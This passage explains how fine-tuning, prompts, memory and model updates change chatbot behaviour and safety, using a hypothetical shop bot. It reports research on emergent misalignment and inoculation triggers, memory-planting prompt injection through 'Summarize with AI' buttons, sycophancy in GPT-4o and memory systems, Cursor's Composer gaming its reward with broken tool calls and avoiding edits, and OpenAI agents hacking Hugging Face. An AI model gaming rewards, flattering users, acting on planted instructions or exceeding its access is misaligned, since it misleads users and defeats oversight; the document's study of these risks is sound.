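The simplest precaution is to add examples of refusals to the training data. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 of them to the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% without them and 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% with them. The first few hundred examples helped, but adding more did not. Even the best result was well above the model's original 5.5%. The researchers did not measure the effect on ordinary tasks. The added examples will probably also make the model refuse more harmless questions, which Li and colleagues also count as a safety change. A shop that adds refusals should therefore check that its bot still answers questions such as how to kill moths in a wool coat.

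Refusal examples are less reassuring when the rest of the data contains harmful material. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But a system prompt that asked for answers in a Python template raised the share to 25.0%, and to 22.3% when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. Code-related prompts could also bring out misalignment in models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Adding harmless data therefore made the models behave better in most situations but made the remaining misalignment harder to find.

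Another approach is to limit how far training moves the weights from their original, safe values, but Lu and colleagues found that distance is a poor guide to safety. They trained a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to their starting values. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2. Because a model has so many weights to adjust, training can reach harmful settings very near the original ones.

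The 2024 study by Qi and colleagues limited changes to the model's predictions instead, and did so mainly for the first five tokens. Their method multiplies each token's normal gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's new probability divided by its original probability, and β sets the strictness of the limit. At the start r is 1, so w is also 1 and training proceeds normally. If a token's probability has doubled and β is 2, w falls to 0.4. With β at 0.1, the value they used after the fifth token, w is still about 0.97. The model remains free to learn the body of an answer, while its opening words become progressively harder to change.

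They combined this limit with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first ten steps. They also tested each part separately on Llama-2:

| Method | Summaries: harmful / task score | Database queries: harmful / task score | Mathematics: harmful / task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.4% / 51.7% | 15.4% / 99.1% | 3.3% / 41.7% |
| Warm-up only | 3.8% / 51.9% | 3.3% / 99.1% | 2.9% / 41.6% |
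| Token limit only | 23.1% / 50.2% | 2.0% / 98.6% | 3.1% / 37.2% |
| Both | 3.2% / 50.1% | 3.2% / 98.5% | 2.0% / 37.4% |

For harmless data, the warm-up alone provided most of the benefit with essentially no loss in task performance. The token limit added little on summaries and lowered the mathematics score by more than four points. It was useful mainly against deliberately harmful data, where a warm-up usually did little. A well-meaning trainer should therefore try the warm-up first. A customer of a hosted service may not be able to, since OpenAI let the 2023 researchers choose only the number of passes through the data.

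Lu and colleagues propose a different limit. Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it has a list of numbers called the final hidden state. Their method saves this list for a few harmful prompts and penalises any drift from it:

L = L_task + λ × average of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h₀ is the saved state, h is the state during training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With eight prompts and training data that was 10% harmful, the average share of harmful answers was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% for standard training. Average task scores were almost identical, at 78.2% and 78.1%. Lisa, an earlier method that restricts movement of the weights, gave 52.5% harmful answers and a task score of 73.5%. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, on mixed data, so the benefit for a harmless file like the shop's is unproven.

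A trainer can also change the instructions in the training examples. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds a prompt to the bad examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable in that setting, for instance by saying that the model may cheat on a coding test. This is meant to make the model less likely to learn to cheat in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler, and it prevented misalignment on the standard questions for all three. However, the inoculation prompt became a trigger for misalignment, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning, reduced this side effect but did not eliminate it.

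Gentler training settings do not seem to prevent emergent misalignment, though they may prevent the loss of refusals. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better outside it. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping training early would work either, because the model was still improving at the task while misalignment grew. The shop's surest remedy is to keep bad examples out of its training file.

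### How many prompts a safety test needs

None of these measures guarantees the original level of safety, so the trainer needs to test the model before and after fine-tuning. Both tests should use the same prompts, system prompt and scoring method. Small losses are harder to detect than a reader would expect from the percentages.

Take the result for mathematics training, where Llama-2's rate rose from 1.5% to 3.3%. On 330 prompts, that is 5 harmful answers before and 11 after. If the prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests the model might receive, the standard error of the difference is

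√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.015 × 0.985 + 0.033 × 0.967)/330] ≈ 0.012

A 95% margin is about twice that, or 2.3 percentage points, so the measured increase of 1.8 points could reflect a true change anywhere from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 4.1. A single test of this size can't show that mathematics training did any harm. Qi and colleagues averaged three rounds, which reduces the effect of random variation between rounds but not of the choice of prompts. For the summaries, the increase was 21.9 points with a margin of 4.8, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

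To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at this level of confidence, a trainer needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts for each model. Starting from a rate of 1.5%, this gives:

| Rate after training | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 23.4% | about 30 |
| 5.0% | about 400 |
| 3.3% | about 1,130 |
| 2.5% | about 3,070 |

Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. The 330-prompt test and AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, have 850 prompts in total, which is too few to detect the mathematics result reliably. Running each prompt several times helps less than adding new ones, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

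The trainer can learn more from a small test by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Suppose the original five harmful answers stayed harmful and six others became harmful. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. If instead eight answers got worse and two improved, the totals would still be 5 and 11, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The shop should therefore keep the verdict on every answer as well as the totals.

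The verdicts contain errors. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 and human reviewers agreed well when they only had to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, scoring 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they used the full five-point scale, the score was 0.54. A person should read at least the answers whose verdict changed.

A large test can still miss the problem if it uses the wrong questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the 20% that involved fish were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The shop should therefore test innocent questions as well as harmful requests, write some of each in the style of its training file, and use the bot's real system prompt. Even if all 330 answers are harmless,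 the true rate of harmful answers to similar requests could be as high as 0.9%.

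## How adaptation in context differs from fine-tuning

In-context adaptation changes a model's behaviour through its context, as the shop did with its line about brevity. The shop can inspect such a change and undo it easily. Some kinds of information also work better in the context than in the weights. But bad text in a prompt can make some models misbehave as broadly as bad training data can.

### The same weights, different probabilities

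The probability that a model gives an answer y depends on its weights θ, the user's question x and the rest of the context c:

P(y | c, x; θ)

Fine-tuning changes the weights θ, and in-context adaptation changes the context c. In the earlier example about worn shoes, the model gave "Thank" a 70% probability of being the first word of its answer and "No" 20%. If the shop adds "Answer in at most two sentences" to the system prompt, the same weights might give "Thank" 15% and "No" 75%, because the model predicts each token using all the earlier ones, which now include the instruction. A request without the instruction gets the old probabilities.

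A system prompt usually states a rule. A developer can also paste in a few questions with short answers, and the model will tend to continue the pattern even if nobody describes it. Retrieved documents supply facts. When a customer asks a shop's bot about returns, the shop's software searches the help pages and puts the relevant passage above the question. If the shop changes the return period on that page from 30 days to 45, the bot's next answer can change too. Stored memories supply facts about a single user in the same way.

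### What happens to a saved preference

In one of OpenAI's examples of ChatGPT's memory, a kindergarten teacher prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities. Suppose she mentions this on Monday and opens a new conversation on Thursday to ask for a lesson about frogs. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes the three steps by which a typical memory system connects the two conversations. The software extracts a short note from Monday's conversation, retrieves it on Thursday because it is relevant, and inserts it into the context with her request. The model then plans a 50-minute lesson. A colleague who makes the same request without the note might get a 30-minute plan, even though the model's weights are the same.

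If the teacher deletes the note, the software can no longer insert it, and the model's answers return to their usual length without any retraining. However, Monday's chat could still supply the preference. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product stores saved memories separately from chats and can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. To remove the preference, the teacher has to delete the memory, the chat and any other source that contains it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the source in place.

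OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. It may also use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models, if the user has left on the setting that allows this. Deleting a memory can't remove its influence from a checkpoint that OpenAI has already trained on it.

### The two methods compared

| | In-context adaptation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Anyone whose requests include the text: one user for a memory, all the shop's customers for its system prompt | Anyone who uses the changed copy: the shop's customers for a private variant, everyone for a shared model |
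| How long it lasts | As long as the software keeps inserting the text | Until someone removes the adapter or changes the checkpoint |
| Whether a person can read the change | Yes, if the product shows the text | Not in the weights; the training examples are readable but may not reveal their effects |
| How to undo it | Edit or delete the text | Remove the adapter or restore the original weights |
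| Cost | Little to set up, but more computing for every reply | Examples and training at the start, then little or no extra for each reply |
| Provider safeguards | Trained refusals stay in the weights, though some prompts get round them; filters on a hosted model still run | Training can weaken refusals; filters can still run on a hosted variant, but a downloaded copy has only those its holder adds |

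A context change can still affect many people. A change to a developer's own system prompt can reach everyone who uses the product, as happened with xAI's Grok chatbot in 2025.

Which method is cheaper depends on how often the model needs the text. If the shop's ten pages of house style come to 5,000 tokens and the bot sends 20,000 replies a month, the instructions add 100 million tokens of input a month. Providers can reduce the cost by reusing calculations for text that doesn't change. Long contexts are still expensive because the model relates every token to the ones before it, and in a standard model this computation roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length.

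### What models learn each way

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through training. One dataset had 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. Some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she had directed. In the test, the researchers reversed the order, giving the model a description and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the correct name and three wrong ones.

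When asked which celebrity matched a description, the model was almost always right with the dataset in its context. After fine-tuning on the same data, it scored close to zero, although guessing would have scored 25%. Training on a name followed by a description makes the description more likely after the name, but does little to make the name more likely after the description. The dataset also included other celebrities whose names sometimes followed their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names instead.

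The shop's bot could have the same problem. If it was trained on "Headphones have a 14-day return period", it might answer a question about headphones correctly but fail when a customer asks which products have a 14-day return period. With the sentence in its context, the bot should be able to answer both questions easily.

The benefit of context varied across the other tests. One used 69 sets of statements about nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning the model on the statements produced better results than chance, and putting them in context worked much better than fine-tuning. Context had a smaller advantage when the model had to reverse comparisons between nonsense things. Performance in context also fell when the researchers replaced the names in the celebrity test with nonsense, so unfamiliar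 words probably made the context harder to use.

A larger dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, again in invented words. For the context test, the researchers used only an eighth of the documents, because the model performed worse as the context grew. Learning from context still worked moderately better than fine-tuning overall. But it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the data, and fine-tuning did get some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the data supported the same conclusions.

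Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the original training examples, then trained on those as well. Fine-tuning then came close to matching adaptation in context on the celebrities and often beat it on the animal categories. The shop could do the same by training its bot on both "Headphones have a 14-day return period" and "The products with a 14-day return period are headphones and speakers".

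Even without the added data, fine-tuning sometimes worked better than context. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did better with fine-tuning on some tests, including logical inferences. In another experiment, models had to learn an invented mathematical procedure. Context generally worked better with few examples but improved little with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. All the models came from one 2024 family, so these differences may be larger or smaller in newer models.

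Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found a clearer advantage for fine-tuning on a different kind of task. They taught 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, artificial languages made of meaningless strings that followed grammar rules. They scored each model on whether it assigned a higher probability to correct strings than to strings with a single error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

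Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 after enough training examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in context, scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning usually scored higher than in-context learning even when both used the same number of examples, and the gap grew as that number rose. When the grammar rules changed after the models had learned the language, the two methods tied, and both handled only the smallest change well.

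The studies are compatible because they measure different things. Ghosh and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could recognise new examples of the same pattern, which is what the shop wants from a house style. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could draw conclusions not stated in the data, which is closer to answering an unexpected question about returns. The shop therefore has good reason to train the style into the weights and keep the returns policy in the context. It should still try prompting for the style first, because Ghosh and colleagues used models without instruction training, and a large assistant may follow a written style guide well enough.

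### Bad examples in a prompt

Adapting a model in context preserves its safety training because the weights don't change, but this does not guarantee safe behaviour. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow examples of bad behaviour in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that others had found after fine-tuning. They attributed it to a conflict between behaving safely and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made it worse.

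In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which prompts have this effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as answers in a question-and-answer pattern for the model to continue or as extracts from reference documents. They then asked it 64 other questions, 35 of them unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or breaking the law.

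On those 35 questions, the financial examples led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% when the same advice came as documents. For sports, the rates were 31.4% and 1.4%. When one user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model given the examples recommended cutting off the user's social support, while the model given the documents suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

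Misalignment required both harmful content and a cue to imitate it, so the pattern itself was not the main cause. When the researchers labelled the question-and-answer pairs as examples of what to avoid, the pairs had no effect. When they told the model to continue the style and attitude of the financial documents, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction with safe documents of similar length produced no misaligned answers.

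Other models were less susceptible. The financial examples raised the rate by only 10.9 percentage points in Grok 4.1, and the researchers found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, two kinds of attack produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system prompt marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence, they produced none in 105 answers for each combination of attack and subject, though a true rate of almost 3% could still give that result by chance. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat the system prompt.

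A system prompt can also make a model misbehave. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of making four open models misbehave on ordinary chat prompts. Another model scored the answers from 0 for harmless to 100 for evil. The average score was 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code, 17.5 with eight examples of evil answers in the prompt, and 49.9 with a system prompt telling the model to be evil. The comparison is uneven because the prompts were openly malicious and the training data was not, but it shows that a model can misbehave without any change to its weights.

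The fine-tuned models in that study gave their worst answers to prompts whose internal representations resembled those of the insecure code. The prompted models showed no such consistent pattern. Anyone who can read the system prompt will see the problem immediately, but someone with only the tuned weights has to find questions that reveal it. Context is still the safer choice for the shop, provided somebody checks what goes into it.

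### Flattery and planted memories

Memory makes checking harder because software, and sometimes a stranger, chooses what to save. One risk is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested for it with synthetic conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a question to which that belief suggested a wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer on questions it had answered correctly without the conversation.

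GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time on moral questions when it had the full earlier conversation in its context. When it had notes from a commercial memory system instead, the rate was 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% on moral questions with Mem0, so the problem affected models from more than one developer.

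The sycophancy seems to come mainly from what the notes leave out. If a user says that lying to a friend is fine and the assistant objects, the system may save the user's opinion without the objection. The model later reads the opinion as an established fact about the user. When the simulated users accepted the correction, Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or saving a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy. On moral questions that the model had first got wrong, accurate memories led it to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time.

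These figures may not apply to the memory features built into ChatGPT and other assistants. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement with users. However, it found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout, and user contexts did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic.

Outsiders can also plant memories in an assistant. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it may favour the company weeks later in a conversation about a purchase. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses.

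Microsoft counted attempts, which varied in success between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own Copilot. But the general weakness is common. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) found that malicious instructions could influence later sessions through all five memory systems tested.

A user who finds a planted note can delete it, which is far easier than removing a bias from the weights. But the user first has to suspect that the note exists. ChatGPT can list sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete and that its summary of a user's memories leaves out some details.

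### Turning context into weights

Some methods use a context to produce a change in the weights. In context distillation, a developer trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it isn't. One version starts with two copies of the model. The first copy reads the shop's ten pages of house style before each question, while the second sees only the question. Training changes the second copy's weights θ′ to reduce

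KL( P(y | c, x; θ) ‖ P(y | x; θ′) )

averaged over many questions. The KL divergence reaches zero if the two copies behave identically. The shop then no longer has to send ten pages with every request, but it can't change the style by editing a line.

Developers have used context distillation in released models, including Llama 2 in 2023. Meta generated answers with a safety instruction in the prompt, then trained the model on those answers without the instruction. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) says that doing this separately for every document or conversation would be too slow and expensive.

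An alternative is a hypernetwork, a second network that produces weights for the first. Once trained, it can process a document once and output a LoRA adapter, with no further training for that document. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context. When researchers hid a fact in a long text, a model with the adapter found it almost every time, even when the text was more than four times as long as the model's context window.

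*Internalizer* (2026) applied the idea to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, using documents of up to 4,096 tokens. The model had to reproduce a new document from the adapter alone. Its first choice for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without the adapter. That is impressive for a single reading, but the test supplied the correct preceding tokens each time, and about 15% of the predictions were still wrong, which could include details such as the number of days in a returns policy.

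Other 2026 papers are still refining the method. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates all parts of the adapter together, and *Latent Merger* (2026) combines adapters made from different documents. These are research systems, while system prompts, document retrieval and text memories are already in everyday products.

Adapters for individual users fall between adaptation in context and full fine-tuning. Businesses can already get their own adapters through hosted fine-tuning. For consumers, a million adapters of 35 megabytes each would take up a manageable 35 terabytes, but testing them all would be much harder than storing them. ChatGPT's documented personalisation relies on remembered information, chats and files, and the documentation doesn't mention personal adapters.

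If a provider moved memories from notes into an adapter, it could still undo the change by removing the adapter. But a planted instruction could end up in the adapter along with a teacher's preference for 50-minute lessons, and she could no longer find it by reading a list of notes.

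## How a developer updates the model everyone uses

Developers test a new version of a shared model before they release it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in tests. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

### From training data to release

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and gave it five major updates over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes an update. Staff test many small changes to the training process separately, such as newer data or a new source of rewards, and then train a single model with all of them.

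To update a model, OpenAI says it starts from a pre-trained base model, trains it on good example answers, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. Because this repeats so much of the training, an update meant to change one behavior can also change others.

The result is a candidate checkpoint. Staff first test it offline, meaning without users, on stored questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. People who know how the model should behave also talk to it to catch problems that don't show up in the scores. OpenAI informally called these sessions "vibe checks".

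Some tests can block a release. In early 2025, these mostly covered harm a malicious user could do with the model, and OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It measured deception and made-up answers mainly to track progress over time. For its most advanced models, it added tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses.

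A candidate that gets this far goes to a small number of users in an A/B test, while others keep the current model. Staff compare how often each group clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers people prefer when they see two side by side, and how they use the product. If the results are good, the company moves everyone to the new model, often in stages. It needs to keep the old checkpoint in case it has to switch back.

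### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have trained on the clicks in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

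Clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the training software scores two possible replies. The total depends on how much weight each reward gets:

| Reply | Main reward | Click reward | Total with 10% weight on clicks | Total with 40% weight on clicks |
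|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid reply at a weight of 10% and the flattering one at any weight above 25%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights, but OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

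The example also shows why testing each change separately might have missed the problem. Two changes that each moved 15% of the weight onto user approval would look safe alone but together would pass the 25% mark. OpenAI also found that stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the good scores against a few people's unease and released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it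 later called "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. Users' immediate approval had become part of the reward and was also part of what the test measured, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect without changing the weights. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours because they wanted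 to keep the service stable.

### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

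Willison compared the account to a good report on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers, and he was particularly pleased about the release notes.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has acted on the first promise. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI also now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These stricter rules came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The stakes there were very different from those of a chatbot that praises bad business plans, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model for being too agreeable.

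The promised sycophancy tests are harder for outsiders to check because they take place inside OpenAI. Researchers can test the released models for sycophancy, as Bensal and colleagues did with GPT-5.2, but they can't tell from the results whether OpenAI ran its own tests before release.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and Composer is its own coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its customers' reactions and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. A company can do this without developing a model from scratch. The makers of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Composer 2 is built on their model.

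Coding models usually learn in simulated environments. It is fairly easy to simulate the computer on which the model writes and runs code, but much harder to simulate the person who gives it instructions. Cursor's method uses real customers instead. In each cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. Its training software uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights.
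3. The new checkpoint goes through automated tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the next cycle can begin.

The short cycle has a technical purpose as well as a commercial one. Reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained generated the answers being rewarded. If Cursor trained for a week on answers from an old checkpoint, the data would match the changing model less and less. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

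Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test with Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. They don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error, so the size and certainty of the gains are hard to judge. Small gains could still add up quickly if Cursor can repeat them several times a day.

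The training also rewarded behaviour that Cursor didn't want, a problem called reward hacking. Composer sometimes has to call a software tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

For example, suppose a good result scores 1 point, a bad one scores −1, and a discarded example scores 0. On a task that Composer gets right 30% of the time, an honest attempt scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. A broken call scores better, because it is discarded and gets 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, so Composer would do better to attempt the task.

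Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix, since a good coding assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward to stabilise the edit rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real, because a customer who needs working code will complain if the model cheats, whereas a simulation will give it a higher score. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But GPT-4o's users were real too, and training on their clicks still made it worse. Whether an edit stays in someone's code is probably a better measure than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has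 to live with the result. However, code with a hidden security flaw can work well enough to stay there for years.

### What testing fits in five hours

The five hours include collecting the data, training the model and releasing it, which leaves only part of that time for testing. With enough machines, a developer can still run automated tests on thousands of coding problems and harmful requests at once, so it could check each new checkpoint for lost skills and weakened refusals.

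An A/B test may fit too, if the product is popular enough. Suppose 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied message and a new checkpoint reduces this by 3.13%, to 9.687%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.09687 × 0.90313) / 0.00313² ≈ 142,000

conversations with each version. A company that collects billions of tokens per cycle may well have that many.

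But the test can measure only what happens before it ends. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and needed until Sunday to confirm the problem, even with hundreds of millions of users. In two days, a developer on a five-hour cycle could release nine more checkpoints. That cycle also leaves no time for experts to spend days talking to each checkpoint, or for outside testers to try to break its safeguards.

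Small losses can also build up over successive checkpoints. If each checkpoint refuses harmful requests 0.1 percentage points less often than the one before, a test of ordinary size won't detect the change. After a week of continuous updates, or about 33 checkpoints, the loss would exceed three points. A developer can guard against this by comparing each candidate with a fixed older checkpoint as well as the latest one. It can also set aside one checkpoint a week for slower tests.

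OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, takes a similar approach to testing for dangerous capabilities. Automated tests can keep up with frequent releases, and occasional "deep dives", such as expert attacks or laboratory studies, check whether those tests are reliable.

Cursor's own cycle may become slower. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work alone for several hours. Customers will then give feedback less often, though it should be clearer because they will be judging finished work.

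### Pinned versions and release notes

A business can avoid surprise updates by requesting a checkpoint by its dated name, which is called pinning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists dated names along with shorter aliases. For example, o1 and o1-2024-12-17 refer to the same model. The developer can later point an alias at a different checkpoint.

Developers eventually retire pinned versions. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants such as those tuned for chat. Preview models may get only two weeks. The company can also retire models faster for safety or legal reasons. On 22 April 2026 it announced that gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, would shut down on 23 October, and suggested GPT-5.5 as a replacement. Switching would be a very large change for a customer who had avoided many smaller ones by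 pinning the old model for years.

Pinning did not help people using ChatGPT in April 2025, because OpenAI switched them to the new GPT-4o and then back again. OpenAI also changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, which altered ChatGPT's behavior before the old weights returned. Users could not tell whether a difference came from the new prompt or from the change in weights.

Pinning also doesn't cover filters outside the model, which a provider may change separately. A shop can check whether its chatbot has changed by sending it the same few hundred questions every week and comparing the answers. It should look for changes in how often the chatbot does something, such as refuse, because the wording can vary each time even if nothing has changed.

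Release notes can describe the changes a developer intended, but not side effects the developer hasn't found. Similarly, OpenAI's public rules for its models, called the Model Spec, describe how the models should behave, which may differ from how ChatGPT behaves on a given day. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported in October 2026 that the company had revised the Model Spec. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

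Frequent updates make release notes harder to write. Cursor could release a checkpoint every five hours, or more than thirty a week, and each might differ from the last only by small changes in billions of weights. Customers would learn very little from a note on each one. A weekly summary of test results, including any declines, would be more useful.

### When the safety frameworks require new tests

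Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out how each company manages the most severe risks from its models. These are company policies, separate from any legal duties. All three base the decision to reassess an existing model mainly on whether it has become more capable.

| Company | When an update needs a new assessment | Other checks |
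|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks the company has publicly analysed | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models |
| OpenAI | When the update could plausibly reach a danger threshold that an existing report on safeguards doesn't cover | Automated tests before release for every model the framework covers |
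| Google DeepMind | When the update adds important capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks | Checks for increased capability on various checkpoints after further training |

A developer may not know whether an update has made a model more capable until it tests the model. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but someone has to discover the increase first. Google DeepMind looks for changes after a training run, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It may then run a lighter version of its tests for dangerous capabilities. If both the increase and its effect on risk are large enough, it runs the full assessment.

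Anthropic's regular reports provide another check, since they include public models that didn't trigger a separate analysis. But an update released just after one report's cut-off date might not be covered for more than six months. Anthropic also publishes system cards for new models, separately from this schedule.

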